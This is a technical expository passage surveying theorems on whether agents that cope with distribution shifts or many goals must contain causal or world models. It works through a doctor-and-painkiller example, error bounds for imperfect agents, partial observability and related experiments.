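3. Conversely, anyone with the exact causal model can calculate an optimal policy after any intervention, for any utility that depends on the same variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the error.

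To extract the model, an observer must know the utility function and the list of variables. "Almost all" excludes coincidences, such as one variable changing how widely another varies without changing its average, when only the average matters to the decision. Such coincidences have probability zero if one draws the environment's probabilities and utilities at random from any smooth distribution.

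### Recovering a probability from a decision

The proof is easiest to follow with one yes-or-no decision and two yes-or-no variables. Suppose that X does cause Y, and that the painkiller's benefit to a patient, minus its cost, is as follows:

| | Without Y | With Y |
|---|---|---|
| Without X | −4 | 1 |
| With X | 2 | 6 |

Withholding the drug always scores 0. An observer knows this table but not how common the diseases are or how they are related. The observer can describe a shift to the doctor and see whether the doctor prescribes the drug.

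Suppose first that everyone has been cured of X. Let *p* be the unknown share of patients who then have Y. The drug's average benefit is

*m* = −4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 5*p* − 4.

The doctor doesn't prescribe, so *m* must be negative, but this shows only that *p* is below 80%. To find the exact value, the observer mixes this shift with another whose effect is already in the table. A random proportion *q* of the patients have been cured of X, and all the others have somehow been given both diseases. The doctor knows *q* but not which patients are in which group. The average benefit is now

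*q* · *m* + (1 − *q*) · 6.

When *q* is small, the doctor prescribes. As *q* increases, the benefit falls in a straight line, and the best decision changes at the critical value where the benefit reaches zero. At that value, *m* = −6(1 − *q*)/*q*. In this example the critical value is *q* = 2/3, which gives *m* = −3 and *p* = 20%. Richens and Everitt find the critical value by trying random values of *q* between 0 and 1 and counting how often the agent makes each decision.

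Three more mixtures complete the model:

| Change for a proportion *q* | Change for everyone else | Critical *q* | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure X | Give both diseases | 2/3 | 20% have Y |
| Give X | Cure both diseases | 1/2 | 50% have Y |
| Cure Y | Give both diseases | 3/4 | 1/3 have X |
| Give Y | Cure both diseases | 3/5 | 1/3 have X |

Giving people X raises the share with Y from 20% to 50%, but changing Y makes no difference to X, so the arrow runs only from X to Y. The observer has recovered the whole causal model from whether the doctor prescribed, without seeing any diagnoses.

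A doctor who had the causal arrow backwards would expect 30% of patients to have Y after a cure for X, and in the first mixture would keep prescribing the drug until *q* reached about 0.71. The drug does more harm than good when *q* is between 0.67 and 0.71. The mistake loses at most about 0.35 points per patient, but any loss means the doctor is not optimal.

### Longer chains of causes

In larger environments, the observer starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works back through their causes. *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, a forum post, explains the reasons for each step. To study a variable further back, the observer picks a path of arrows from it to the utility and fixes every variable off the path, which removes most of the unknowns. If the variable has more than two values, a local intervention merges them into two, so that only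 one unknown probability is left.

The critical proportion again gives the average difference in utility between two decisions, *Q*. From the part of the model already found, the observer can calculate what this difference would be for each of the variable's two values, *β*₁ and *β*₂. The probability of the first value is then

(*Q* − *β*₂) / (*β*₁ − *β*₂).

In the doctor's case after a cure for X, *Q* is −3, *β*₁ is 1 (with Y) and *β*₂ is −4 (without Y), which gives 1/5 as before. The observer can identify the direct causes by changing the fixed variables one at a time, repeating the calculation, and seeing which changes alter the answer.

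Some variables matter only as evidence. A rash might indicate that a patient probably has X without affecting how well the painkiller works. To study the causes of the rash, the proof uses a case where the doctor sees only the rash. For variables that affect the utility in other ways, it uses a case where the doctor observes nothing.

Richens and Everitt count hiding an observation as a local intervention. Another forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, disagrees, because setting the rash to a constant would also change anything else the rash causes, whereas hiding it changes only what the doctor sees. The objection seems right, but it doesn't damage the proof. It means the agent must cope with losing some or all of its senses, as well as with changes in the environment.

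### Agents that make mistakes

Now suppose the doctor's regret may be as high as 0.3 points. Prescribing and withholding must then be within 0.3 points of each other wherever the decision flips. If the observer sees the flip at *q* = 2/3, then *m* lies between −3.45 and −2.55, and the share of patients with Y after a cure for X lies between 11% and 29%. In general, the error in *m* is at most *δ*/*q*, so halving the maximum regret *δ* halves the margin of error.

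The same calculation shows that between 35% and 65% of patients have Y after everyone is given X. This range doesn't overlap with the other, so the observer can still be sure that X affects Y. If the regret may reach 0.6 points, the ranges widen to 2–38% and 20–80%. These overlap, so X might have no effect. The procedure draws an arrow only when the ranges don't overlap, so it never adds a false arrow, but it can miss weak effects.

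According to *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, the proof for imperfect agents makes three assumptions that Richens and Everitt don't state:

- The agent doesn't choose at random.
- Its regret is low in every situation it might observe, not just on average.
- Its decisions flip in a simple pattern as the mixture changes.

The last two assumptions add no restriction when the agent has only two options and no observations, because it can choose either option only in the narrow range where they are almost equally good. The assumption about randomness does restrict the result, because an agent that occasionally chooses at random could have low regret without having a definite point at which its decision flips.

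Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They chose the probabilities, the utilities and the direction of the arrow at random. The simulated agent chose at random when the worse decision was within the permitted regret, and otherwise made the better decision. Errors in both the graph and the probabilities increased with regret, apparently less than proportionally. Even when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in average utility between the two decisions, measured before any shift, the procedure found the right graph in about 90% of environments, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

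These results show that the calculation tolerates a fair amount of error. But the simulation computed the agent's decisions from the true probabilities, so the results are not evidence that trained agents behave this way.

### Does it matter that the agent knows what has changed?

Real agents rarely receive a description of each shift, and when they do, they may still have to work out how to respond. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which uses the same definition of an agent, gives the example of an AI trained to answer questions about the weather from a report of measurements. Suppose a shift makes the wind measurement unreliable, and the report says "no wind". An agent that copes with the shift answers from how common wind usually is, or from what the other measurements suggest, instead of repeating the report.

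The doctor likewise hears that everyone has been cured of X, but not that 20% of patients now have Y. With the second fact, the doctor could find the best decision by simple arithmetic, without causal knowledge. The theorem depends on the difference between knowing what someone changed and knowing its effects.

Richens and Everitt argue that their result also covers agents that don't know which shift has occurred, because these agents face a harder task. An agent that does well without a description of the shift could do equally well with one by ignoring it. The uninformed agent therefore needs at least the knowledge that an informed agent needs.

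This argument is valid, but few uninformed agents may meet the theorem's conditions. A doctor with no observations and no description must make the same decision after every shift. Prescribing loses 4 points per patient when nobody has either disease, and withholding loses 6 when everyone has both. So an uninformed agent can have low regret after every shift only if its observations reveal enough about what has changed. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* makes the related criticism that real agents learn about changes through senses that are part of the world, whereas in the theorem the description reaches the agent from outside the causal graph.

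An agent could also learn what causes what by experiment. A doctor might arrive on each new ward knowing nothing, try the drug on some patients but not others, and then stick with whichever option worked better. Once the trials are over, this doctor's decisions satisfy the theorem's conditions, and an observer could extract the same causal model from them. But the doctor got the causal information from the patients on each ward, only after arriving.

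Richens and Everitt therefore limit their conclusion about agents to those that adapt without retraining. For agents that retrain, they conclude instead that the data from the old and new conditions must together be enough to determine the causal graph. Records of untreated patients would not be enough, because they fit either arrow. No training method that used only these records could guarantee good decisions after every shift, unless it made further assumptions about how causes work.

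*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows how an agent that already has a causal model could handle an unknown shift, but it doesn't show that an agent needs such a model to do so. The agent keeps a probability for every combination of a state and a possible shift, and uses these to plan. An established family of planning methods for problems with hidden states still works here.

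### Coping with only some changes

The theorem requires low regret after every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, far more than anyone expects of a real agent. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that cope with fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, though less. They don't prove this, and the doctor's case shows how little causal knowledge such an agent might reveal.

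Suppose the doctor has to cope only with changes in who has X. The drug's average benefit is −3 when nobody has X and 4 when everyone does. A second doctor believes that X has no effect on Y and that 31.25% of patients have Y regardless. This doctor would put the two benefits at about −2.44 and 3.25. Both figures are the true ones scaled down by the same factor, so the two doctors make the same decision after every mixture of changes to X. The second doctor therefore has no regret, even though they are wrong about the only causal relation in the environment.

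An observer could tell these doctors apart by mixing in a shift whose effect is known exactly, such as giving everyone both diseases. But that shift also changes Y, and the doctor in the example did not have to cope with changes to Y. As with the tasks in Wentworth's theorem, the shifts must be varied enough that each wrong belief worsens the agent's decisions.

An agent also needs less causal knowledge to cope with a changed goal than with changed conditions. Richens and colleagues note that coping with a changed goal doesn't require the agent to know how variables affect one another at the same moment.

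### Decisions that change the environment

The painkiller doesn't affect the diseases, but most actions are useful because they change something, as when a thermostat warms a room or a robot moves an object. The 2024 theorems don't cover such actions, so they exclude most control problems and most of reinforcement learning. This fits poorly with Richens and Everitt's remark that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'". Richens and Everitt expected that later work could remove the restriction, since it served mainly to simplify the proofs.

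Ceriscioli and Mohan removed this restriction the following year. They published the full result as *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. One of their examples is an AI that controls a sprinkler. It knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and its utility rewards wet grass but penalises using the sprinkler. The AI's decision affects its utility partly by changing the state of the grass, so the original theorems don't apply.

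The new theorem also has demanding conditions. The agent must be optimal after every mixture of local interventions, though Ceriscioli and Mohan wrote in their workshop paper that they were working on an extension to imperfect agents. The observer must know which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects those variables, and with what probabilities.

A simpler version of the sprinkler example, without the rain, shows why the observer needs some such knowledge. Wet grass is worth 1 point, and running the sprinkler deducts a small amount. The sprinkler might raise the chance of wet grass from 30% to 90%, or from 20% to 80%. Either way, it adds 0.6 points on average before the deduction. Any local intervention on the grass, or any mixture of such interventions, changes this gain by the same amount in both cases, so the best decision is also the same in both. The observer can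 therefore learn from the agent's decisions how much the sprinkler changes the chance of wet grass, but not what that chance is with the sprinkler on or off.

Ceriscioli and Mohan partly avoid this problem for agents that make decisions over time. They treat the agent's previous action as a variable in the environment, so the observer can intervene on it and see how the agent's next decision changes. From this, the observer can recover the whole transition function, provided that the same probabilities apply at every step and the reward depends directly on the action. The observer must still know about any effects an action has within its own time step.

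The method also works when an environment has several agents and only one of them is robust. An observer can recover the causal model from that agent's policies and then calculate the best policies for the others. In the worst case, however, the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of variables, and 20 yes-or-no variables already have about a million combinations of values.

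## Must an agent that can pursue many goals contain a world model?

Richens and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose goals change while their environment stays the same. They proved that if such an agent does well enough on enough different goals, an observer can calculate the environment's transition function from the agent's policy, to within a known error.

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition function must stay the same, and the agent must always see the current state. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, though this may take many attempts. Cifuentes's toy environment, a row of five positions, meets these conditions. A kitchen with a vase doesn't, because no action can put the vase back together once it breaks.

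The simplest goal is to reach any of a set of states, or of state-action pairs, either now, at the next step, or eventually, with no time limit. Longer goals put several of these sub-goals in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal depth, *n*. A goal can also allow alternative sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. This goal has two alternative sequences of three sub-goals each, so its depth is three.

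The agent may use its whole history to choose an action, but it can't choose randomly. (Cifuentes and Nayebi later covered agents that act randomly, and agents that can't see the full state.) On every goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible, so *δ* is the largest regret it may have.

### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose an observer wants to know how often a move to the left from the middle position succeeds. The true figure is 72%, but the observer doesn't know this. The agent starts at the right-hand end, and the observer gives it a goal with two options:

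- Move left first. After that, try the move left from the middle ten times, and succeed at most *k* times.
- Move right first. After that, try the move left from the middle ten times, and succeed more than *k* times.

The first move commits the agent to one of the options, and nothing it does afterwards can improve its chances. It can always return to the middle and try again, and each try has the same probability of success regardless of what happened before. The number of successes, *X*, therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin. The agent's best possible chance is P(*X* ≤ *k*) if it commits to "at most" and P(*X* > *k*) if it commits to "more than".

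| *k* | Chance of at most *k* | Chance of more than *k* | Choice if *δ* = 0 | Choice if *δ* = 0.5 | Choice if *δ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 97% | more than | more than | more than |
| 5 | 12% | 88% | more than | more than | either |
| 6 | 30% | 70% | more than | more than | either |
| 7 | 56% | 44% | at most | either | either |
| 8 | 82% | 18% | at most | at most | either |
| 9 | 96% | 4% | at most | at most | at most |

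The observer raises *k* from zero, finds the first value at which the agent chooses "at most", and divides that value by the number of tries. A perfect agent switches at 7, which gives an estimate of 0.7. An agent with a regret of up to 0.5 switches at 7 or 8. An agent with a regret of up to 0.9 can switch anywhere from 5 to 9, so the estimate is rougher.

The regulator that leaves the boiler on low all year passed the 1970 theorem's test, but an agent that always makes the same first move would fail this one, because it would need to go right at *k* = 4 and left at *k* = 9.

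The observer needs to see only the agent's first move for each goal, not any of the tries. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions to estimate. With 25 tries for each transition and a search that halves the possible range of *k* at every step, the observer needs about five questions per transition, or about 10,000 in total.

However, the observer must already know the list of states and actions, and must be right that the agent is competent. An agent that wrongly put the chance of success at 40% would switch at 4, and the observer would also arrive at 40%.

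### The error bound

Let *p* be the probability that the observer wants, *N* the number of tries and *K* the value of *k* at which the choice switches. At *K* the agent chose "at most", so P(*X* ≤ *K*) is at least 1 − *δ* times P(*X* > *K*). At *K* − 1 it chose "more than", so P(*X* ≥ *K*) is at least 1 − *δ* times P(*X* < *K*). Each pair of probabilities adds up to 1, which means that

P(*X* ≤ *K*) ≥ (1 − *δ*)/(2 − *δ*) and P(*X* ≥ *K*) ≥ (1 − *δ*)/(2 − *δ*).

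For a perfect agent both probabilities are at least one half, so *K* is a median of the number of successes. For an imperfect agent *K* may lie to one side of the median, but a substantial part of the distribution must still lie beyond *K*.

A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean. Here it puts *K* within √(*N* *p*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *δ*)) of the average number of successes, *N* *p*. Each try takes two sub-goals, one for making the attempt and one for its result, and the opening move adds another, so *n* = 2*N* + 1. Dividing by *N* gives the bound that Richens and colleagues state:

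error ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

If a transition happens half the time, the error is at most 0.10 for a perfect agent and goals up to depth 51, which allows 25 tries. An agent with *δ* = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if this holds for goals up to depth 1,001, the error is at most about 0.07. Greater depth can make up for poor performance because, for a given transition, the error bound depends only on the product of *n* − 1 and 1 − *δ*.

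Richens and colleagues also state a faster rate for small regret and deep goals, where the error is of order *δ*/√*n* + 1/*n*. This is compatible with the formula above, which is looser because it has to hold for every combination of *p*, *n* and *δ* and relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the mean and the variance. The proof of the faster rate instead approximates the binomial distribution by a normal distribution.

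For a perfect agent, only the 1/*n* term remains, because the median of a binomial distribution is within one of its mean. With 25 tries, the error is at most 1/25, or 0.04, not 0.10. For an agent with a fixed regret above zero, the error still falls only as 1/√*n*, but the general formula overstates it. In the example with *δ* = 0.9 and 500 tries, a direct calculation shows that the switch must come between 235 and 265, which limits the error to 0.03.

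### Rare transitions

The bound limits the absolute error, so it is weak for rare events. If *p* is 0.001 and *n* is 51, the bound is about 0.006, which is six times the probability.

In the extraction procedure, a perfect agent given 25 tries chooses "at most 0" whenever 25 failures in a row are more likely than not, which is true for any *p* below about 2.7%. The observer then estimates *p* as zero, whether it is one in fifty or one in a million. The agent doesn't need to know the difference either, since it makes the same choices in both cases. With 500 tries, the cut-off drops to about 0.14%. An agent with fairly short goals can therefore do well on goals of this kind without learning about unlikely outcomes, even important ones such as a fall down the stairs.

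Other goals can test for knowledge of rare transitions at much less depth. Suppose the environment also has a move that works exactly half the time. The observer could let the agent choose between achieving the rare transition once and succeeding at this move several times in a row. If the rare transition's probability *p* is 0.001, a perfect agent will prefer it to ten successes in a row, which have a probability of 0.00098, but not to nine, which have a probability of 0.00195. These choices show that *p* lies between the two figures, using goals only 21 deep. The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth *n*, including these, so the policy of an agent that meets the assumption can contain more information about rare events than the stated bound suggests. An agent that is competent only at goals about common events may know nothing about rare ones.

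### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues also proved a result in the opposite direction for *myopic* agents, which they define as agents that pursue only goals they must achieve at the next step. Even if such an agent is perfect, its policy is compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any given transition probability.

A myopic agent needs to know only which action is most likely to achieve the goal. If moving right reaches the target 90% of the time and moving left reaches it 20% of the time, the agent moves right. It would do the same if the figures were 9% and 2%. The proof uses an extreme case, an environment in which every action has the same effects. Every policy is then optimal for immediate goals, so an observer learns nothing about those effects from the policy.

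The result doesn't depend on this tie between the actions. We can add to any environment a lottery that chooses the next state 99% of the time, regardless of what the agent does. For any set of target states, the lottery adds the same amount to every action's chance of reaching the target and shrinks the original differences between actions a hundredfold, without changing their order. The best action for every immediate goal therefore stays the same. If the lottery reaches the target half the time, chances of 90% and 20% become 50.4% and 49.7%. If it reaches the target one time in twenty, they become about 5.9% and 5.2%, and the agent still moves right, as it does in the other cases.

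An agent's choices reveal more when its goals are longer, because a longer goal can require it to choose between two results of the same action. For example, if the agent must choose between "at most 7 successes" and "more than 7" at moving left from the middle, the right choice depends on how likely that move is to succeed. With an immediate goal, the right choice depends only on which action makes a given result likelier.

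A myopic agent's policy still contains some information about the environment. The result of Harwood and colleagues on optimal policies for a single reward holds even when only the next step counts, provided that the agent might start in any state. With five states and two actions, such a policy carries 5 bits, one for each state, because it shows which action is better there. The theorem on myopic agents rules out estimates of the probabilities, but not comparisons between actions.

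### How much competence does the theorem assume?

The theorem as stated requires low regret on every goal up to depth *n*, and the number of these goals is enormous. Ten tries at a single transition can produce 1,024 sequences of success and failure, and any set of these sequences makes a possible goal, so that transition alone has 2¹⁰²⁴ goals, a number with 309 digits.

The proof uses far fewer goals, since the observer needs only one per transition for each value of *k*. These goals are still complicated, since "at most 7 successes in 10 tries" covers 968 sequences. Cifuentes showed that goals with only two sequences are enough, such as a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures.

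Such choices can narrow *p* to a small range. If *p* = 0.72, the chance of ten successes in a row is 3.7%, of two failures in a row 7.8%, and of three failures in a row 2.2%. A perfect agent therefore chooses two failures over ten successes, and ten successes over three failures. An observer can conclude from these two choices that *p* is between 0.70 and 0.755. The error in Cifuentes's method falls as log *n*/*n*, faster than 1/√*n*, as long as the regret is below one half. Regret adds less error here because the chance of a run shrinks by a constant factor with each extra try, so an agent that misjudges the odds by a fixed factor will switch only a few tries too early or too late.

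Harwood and colleagues object that the class of goals "feels unnatural", and that success at these goals amounts to modelling the transition probabilities. People don't ask a cleaning robot, for example, to slip on the kitchen floor at most seven times in ten. The objection fairly describes the proof, whose goals are in effect bets on how often something will happen. The theorem mostly establishes that an agent can't reliably win such bets without information about the frequency. Ordinary tasks contain similar bets, as when a robot must choose between a short route through a door that often sticks and a long route that is always open. But an agent could do well on every task people give it without facing enough of these choices to determine every probability.

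Another difficulty is that small losses add up over long goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that if an agent ignores the past when choosing actions and is less than optimal, then for any *δ* below 1 there is some depth at which it breaks the limit on some goal. For example, an agent that loses 1% of its chance of success at each repetition of a task will have less than a tenth of the best possible chance after 230 repetitions. To stay within *δ* = 0.9 over 1,001 sub-goals, an agent can lose only about 0.2% at each, so *δ* = 0.9 is a demanding standard at that depth, even though it sounds lenient.

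Lu and colleagues conclude that real agents are competent only in parts of their environment. Their method certifies one transition at a time. The observer offers the agent a choice between exactly *r* successes and exactly *r* + 1, and the resulting error is of order 1/*n* + *δ*. At depth 100 and with little regret, their error bound is 0.67%, compared with 5.3% from the 2025 formula.

The improvement has two drawbacks. First, the part of the error due to *δ* doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper, because neighbouring numbers of successes are almost equally likely. In 100 tries at an even chance, 56 successes are about four fifths as likely as 55, so an agent with *δ* = 0.2 could choose 56 over 55, although the average is 50. Second, the observer must already know the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to certify the transition, so the method can check what an agent knows but can't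 be used to discover an unknown environment.

Lu and colleagues also prove that the observer needs some evidence of competence. If an agent falls short of the required performance on some set of goals, one can always construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would meet the standard.

### The experiments

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible results in each state, so their probabilities averaged at least 0.2. The researchers trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with 10 agents trained on different data for each amount of experience. They then queried the agents using a simplified procedure that compares runs of successes with runs of failures, at depths from 10 to 600.

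The agents were far from meeting the theorem's assumption. At every depth and amount of training, they failed completely on some goals, so their worst regret was 1 and the bound guaranteed nothing. Their average regret was much lower, and the extraction still worked. At depth 600, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.031 for agents with 10,000. The researchers also measured how deep the goals could get before an agent's average regret exceeded 4%. The error fell roughly as this depth to the power −1/2, the same rate as in the theorem.

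For a given amount of experience, deeper questions soon stopped reducing the error. With 10,000 steps, the error was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200, and it was no lower at depth 600. This is probably because each agent estimated the transition function from its experience and planned with that estimate. Once the questions were deep enough, the procedure recovered the agent's estimate almost exactly, including its mistakes.

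The procedure had access only to the agents' choices, so the results are good evidence that one can recover a model from behaviour even when the worst-case assumption fails. But they don't show that agents trained without a model come to contain one, because the researchers had built a model into every agent.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) provides some evidence on that question from agents trained by Q-learning, a model-free method in which the agent learns how much future reward to expect from each action. In one task, an agent controlling a simulated arm with two joints trained on just four goals, all defined by the position of the fingertip. The researchers extracted an accurate model of the arm's movement from this agent. A policy trained on that model was close to optimal on all three test tasks.

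The researchers also varied the size of the agent's neural network. Agents that earned more reward had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). A larger network could improve reward and model accuracy separately, so the correlation doesn't prove that the agents earned more because of better models. But it is consistent with the theorem's conclusion extending to agents of this kind.

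Lu and colleagues looked at how unevenly an agent's knowledge is spread. In a 625-state maze, they placed a key and a door at transitions that their method had certified, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly optimal routes. When the goal was to write on the paper, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

### New goals and new conditions

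An agent may need causal knowledge to cope with changed conditions, the subject of the 2024 theorem, that it does not need to cope with new goals. Richens and colleagues give the example of an environment with two variables, *X* and *Y*, where *X* affects *Y* within a single time step. The transition function gives the probability of each combination of *X* and *Y* after each action, and an agent can use it to plan for any goal. But almost any such set of probabilities could arise whether *X* affects *Y* or *Y* affects *X*.

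For example, suppose that each day the doctor visits one of two wards and meets a random patient, who may have one, both or neither of the two diseases from the painkiller example. On one ward, 1/6 of the patients have both diseases, 1/6 have only X, 2/15 have only Y and 8/15 have neither. With these four figures and the corresponding four for the other ward, the doctor can choose the best ward for any goal, such as meeting a patient with both diseases before meeting one with neither. The doctor only needs to know which disease causes the other when planning for a change in conditions, such as a cure for X.

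The transition function contains some causal knowledge, including the effects of each action and any effect that the value of *X* today has on *Y* tomorrow. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge an agent with many goals must have.

They conclude that coping with new conditions requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Their example supports half of this claim by showing that an agent can cope with new goals without knowing the causal direction. The claim also requires that any agent that copes with new conditions know the whole transition function, and the sprinkler example from the previous section is a counterexample. An AI with that single goal needs to know only how much the sprinkler raises the chance of wet grass, whereas an agent with many goals would also need to know the chance itself. The claim is true of an agent that must cope with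 new conditions and new goals at once.

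## Do the results hold for imperfect agents, hidden states and single goals?

Richens and colleagues tested their extraction procedure on agents that failed completely on some goals. Their theorem guarantees nothing for such agents, but the procedure still worked. A theorem by Nayebi helps to explain why, because it requires a limit only on the agent's *average* regret over the goals the observer uses. It also allows the agent to choose at random, as many trained agents do.

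### Average regret

The observer again asks about one transition at a time, by offering a choice between "at most *k* successes" and "more than *k* successes" in *n* tries. (In this section *n* counts tries, so these goals have a depth of 2*n* + 1.) An agent that chooses at random has some probability *w* of picking the option that is less likely to succeed. Nayebi's betting lemma connects this probability to regret. If the better option succeeds with probability *u* and the worse one with probability *v*, then

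regret = *w* · (*u* − *v*)/*u*.

The proof takes one line. The agent succeeds with probability (1 − *w*)*u* + *wv*, which is *w*(*u* − *v*) less than *u*, so its regret, the shortfall as a fraction of *u*, is *w*(*u* − *v*)/*u*.

When the move that succeeds 72% of the time is tried ten times, there is an 82% chance of at most 8 successes and an 18% chance of more than 8. Betting on more than 8 gives up 78% of the achievable chance of success, so an agent whose regret on this goal is 0.02 makes that bet less than 3% of the time. With a threshold of 7, the chances are 56% and 44%. The wrong bet then gives up only about a fifth of the achievable chance of success, and the same regret allows it about 9% of the time. Low regret therefore limits mistakes more tightly when the two chances are far apart than when they are close.

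Nayebi measures how lopsided a bet is by its *margin*, the distance between the better option's probability and one half. When the margin is at least *γ*, choosing the worse option loses at least a fraction *c* = 4*γ*/(1 + 2*γ*) of the achievable success. With a margin of 0.25, the options have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so the loss is 0.50 out of 0.75, and *c* is two thirds.

A random agent may have no definite threshold at which it switches. The observer instead adds up the agent's probability of choosing "more than" over all the thresholds from 0 to *n*, subtracts one half, and divides by *n*. For a perfect agent, the sum is simply the number of thresholds below the switch. For other agents there are two sources of error:

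- On bets with a margin below *γ*, the agent may do anything. There are at most about *t*√*n* of these, where *t* = √((1 + 2*γ*)/(1 − 2*γ*)).
- On all the other bets, the betting lemma limits the total probability of mistakes to the total regret divided by *c*.

Dividing by *n* gives Nayebi's bound, in which *δ* is the average regret and the last term is a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*:

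average error ≤ *t*/√*n* + *δ*/*c* + O(1/*n*).

With a margin of 0.25, 100 tries and an average regret of 0.02, the first term is 0.17 and the second is 0.03, which add up to about 0.20 before the remainder. The first term is larger than it needs to be. For a transition that happens half the time, it allows for 17 close bets, but only 6 of the 101 thresholds have a margin below 0.25.

A more serious difficulty is that the error is an average over every combination of state, action and next state. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. Someone who guessed zero for every transition, without consulting any agent, would have an average error of 0.05, well below the bound of 0.20.

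Average regret is a lenient test for the same reason. Suppose each action has five equally likely results. With 100 tries, an agent that always chose "at most", whatever the transition and the threshold, would have an average regret of only about 0.04, because most transitions never happen and "at most" is always right for those. An average regret of 0.02 is therefore only half that of an agent that knows nothing about its environment. The theorem is informative when the number of tries is large and the regret is small compared with one divided by the number of states.

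Cifuentes also allows random choices but keeps the worst-case assumption that the agent's regret is at most *δ* on every goal. The result requires *δ* to be below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin between "at most" and "more than" succeeds half the time, so its regret on these goals can't exceed one half even if the best possible agent always succeeds, yet its choices contain no information about the environment. An agent that can't randomise can't use this strategy, which is why the theorem of Richens and colleagues could tolerate a regret of 0.9. With 100 tries, Cifuentes's bound on the error is about 0.09 when *δ* is 0.2 and 0.14 when *δ* is 0.45, and it applies to each transition separately.

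### Hidden states

Most agents see only part of their surroundings. The two papers reach different conclusions about such agents, and both are right because they state the agent's goals differently. Cifuentes proves that the bound for random policies holds unchanged under partial observability. Nayebi argues that one can no longer recover the transition function from low regret in this setting.

Cifuentes states goals in terms of the environment's true states. Suppose an agent with no senses is in the row of five positions and must first choose between at most 7 and more than 7 successes in ten attempts to move left from the middle. The agent can't tell when it is in the middle, but if it moves at random for long enough, it will make ten attempts there, each with a 72% chance of success. The goal has no deadline, so moving at random is as good as any plan, and only the opening choice matters.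 To choose well, the agent still needs information about the probability of success, even though it will never find out whether it has won.

Cifuentes calls the result "somewhat counterintuitive" and notes that it might fail if the goals penalised delay. An agent without senses also couldn't learn the probabilities from experience, because its experience would be the same in every environment. A designer would have to supply them. The theorem is sound, but its premise is very hard for such an agent to satisfy.

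Nayebi states goals in terms of what the agent will observe. The earlier proof then no longer works, because the chance of an observation depends on the hidden state, and the agent's choices reflect only a mixture of the possibilities. Two environments with different hidden workings can produce the same observations with the same probabilities, whatever the agent does, so no goal about observations could be used to distinguish them. Cifuentes makes the same point about the extreme case, in which all states look alike and the best policies for such goals don't depend on the transition function.

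The agent may still need to know what it will observe. Nayebi defines a *test* as a fixed series of actions and a set of observations that count as success, such as pushing a door and seeing it open. The agent bets for or against success, the environment carries out the actions, and the agent wins if its bet was right. The agent's *history* is everything it has observed and done so far, and its *memory* is whatever it retains of that history when it places its bets.

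Suppose a robot is facing a closed door. If it heard the lock click earlier, the door will open 10% of the time, and otherwise it will open 90% of the time. The door looks the same in both cases. If the robot's memory is also the same, it must bet on "opens" with the same probability *q* in both. It then makes the worse bet with probability *q* if the lock clicked and 1 − *q* if it didn't, which averages one half whatever *q* is. The worse bet succeeds 10% of the time instead of 90%, which loses 8/9 of the achievable success, so the robot's average regret over the two cases is at least 0.44. If a tenth of all evaluations are of this kind, its overall regret is at least 0.044. A robot with lower regret than this must store the two histories differently at least some of the time.

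The general theorem has the same form. Let *A* be the share of evaluations in which the agent's memory merges two histories that look alike at present but call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least *γ*. Then

average regret ≥ *A* · *c*/2.

This extends Wentworth's result about memory to imperfect agents and doesn't assume that the memory is as small as possible, but it requires the memory to distinguish fewer histories. The best bet is the same whether the chance is 90% or 60%, so the robot could merge histories that give those two chances without any regret.

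Bets at even odds can therefore conceal a great deal, even if the agent never makes a mistake. Nayebi proves this with a simple device that shows either 0 forever or 1 forever. If the chance of 0 is 60%, the best bet on every possible test is the same as it would be if the chance were 90%. The remedy is to vary the odds, like the price of the rain ticket. The agent chooses between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, for *K* lotteries with evenly spaced chances. The fraction of lotteries that it turns down is an estimate of the test's probability, with a mean squared error of at most

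2*δ* + 1/(4*K*²).

With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most about 0.07 when the average regret is 0.001, but it could be as large as 0.21 when the average regret is 0.02. An observer can also recover the rule for updating the predictions, under further assumptions about how they change with each new observation.

These tasks are close to pure forecasting, since the agent doesn't choose its actions during a test. Nayebi replies that this loses no generality, because any agent can privately commit to one of two plans before it acts. But this doesn't show that an agent good at its ordinary work would also be good at the bets. For example, a robot that always takes another route when it meets a closed door doesn't need to remember whether the door is locked.

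### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose the recovery rate among a doctor's patients is 50% with or without a certain drug. One explanation is that the drug does nothing. Another is that it cures everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevents the recovery of everyone who would otherwise have recovered. Under the first explanation, a patient who recovered without the drug would also have recovered with it, but under the second that patient would have stayed ill.

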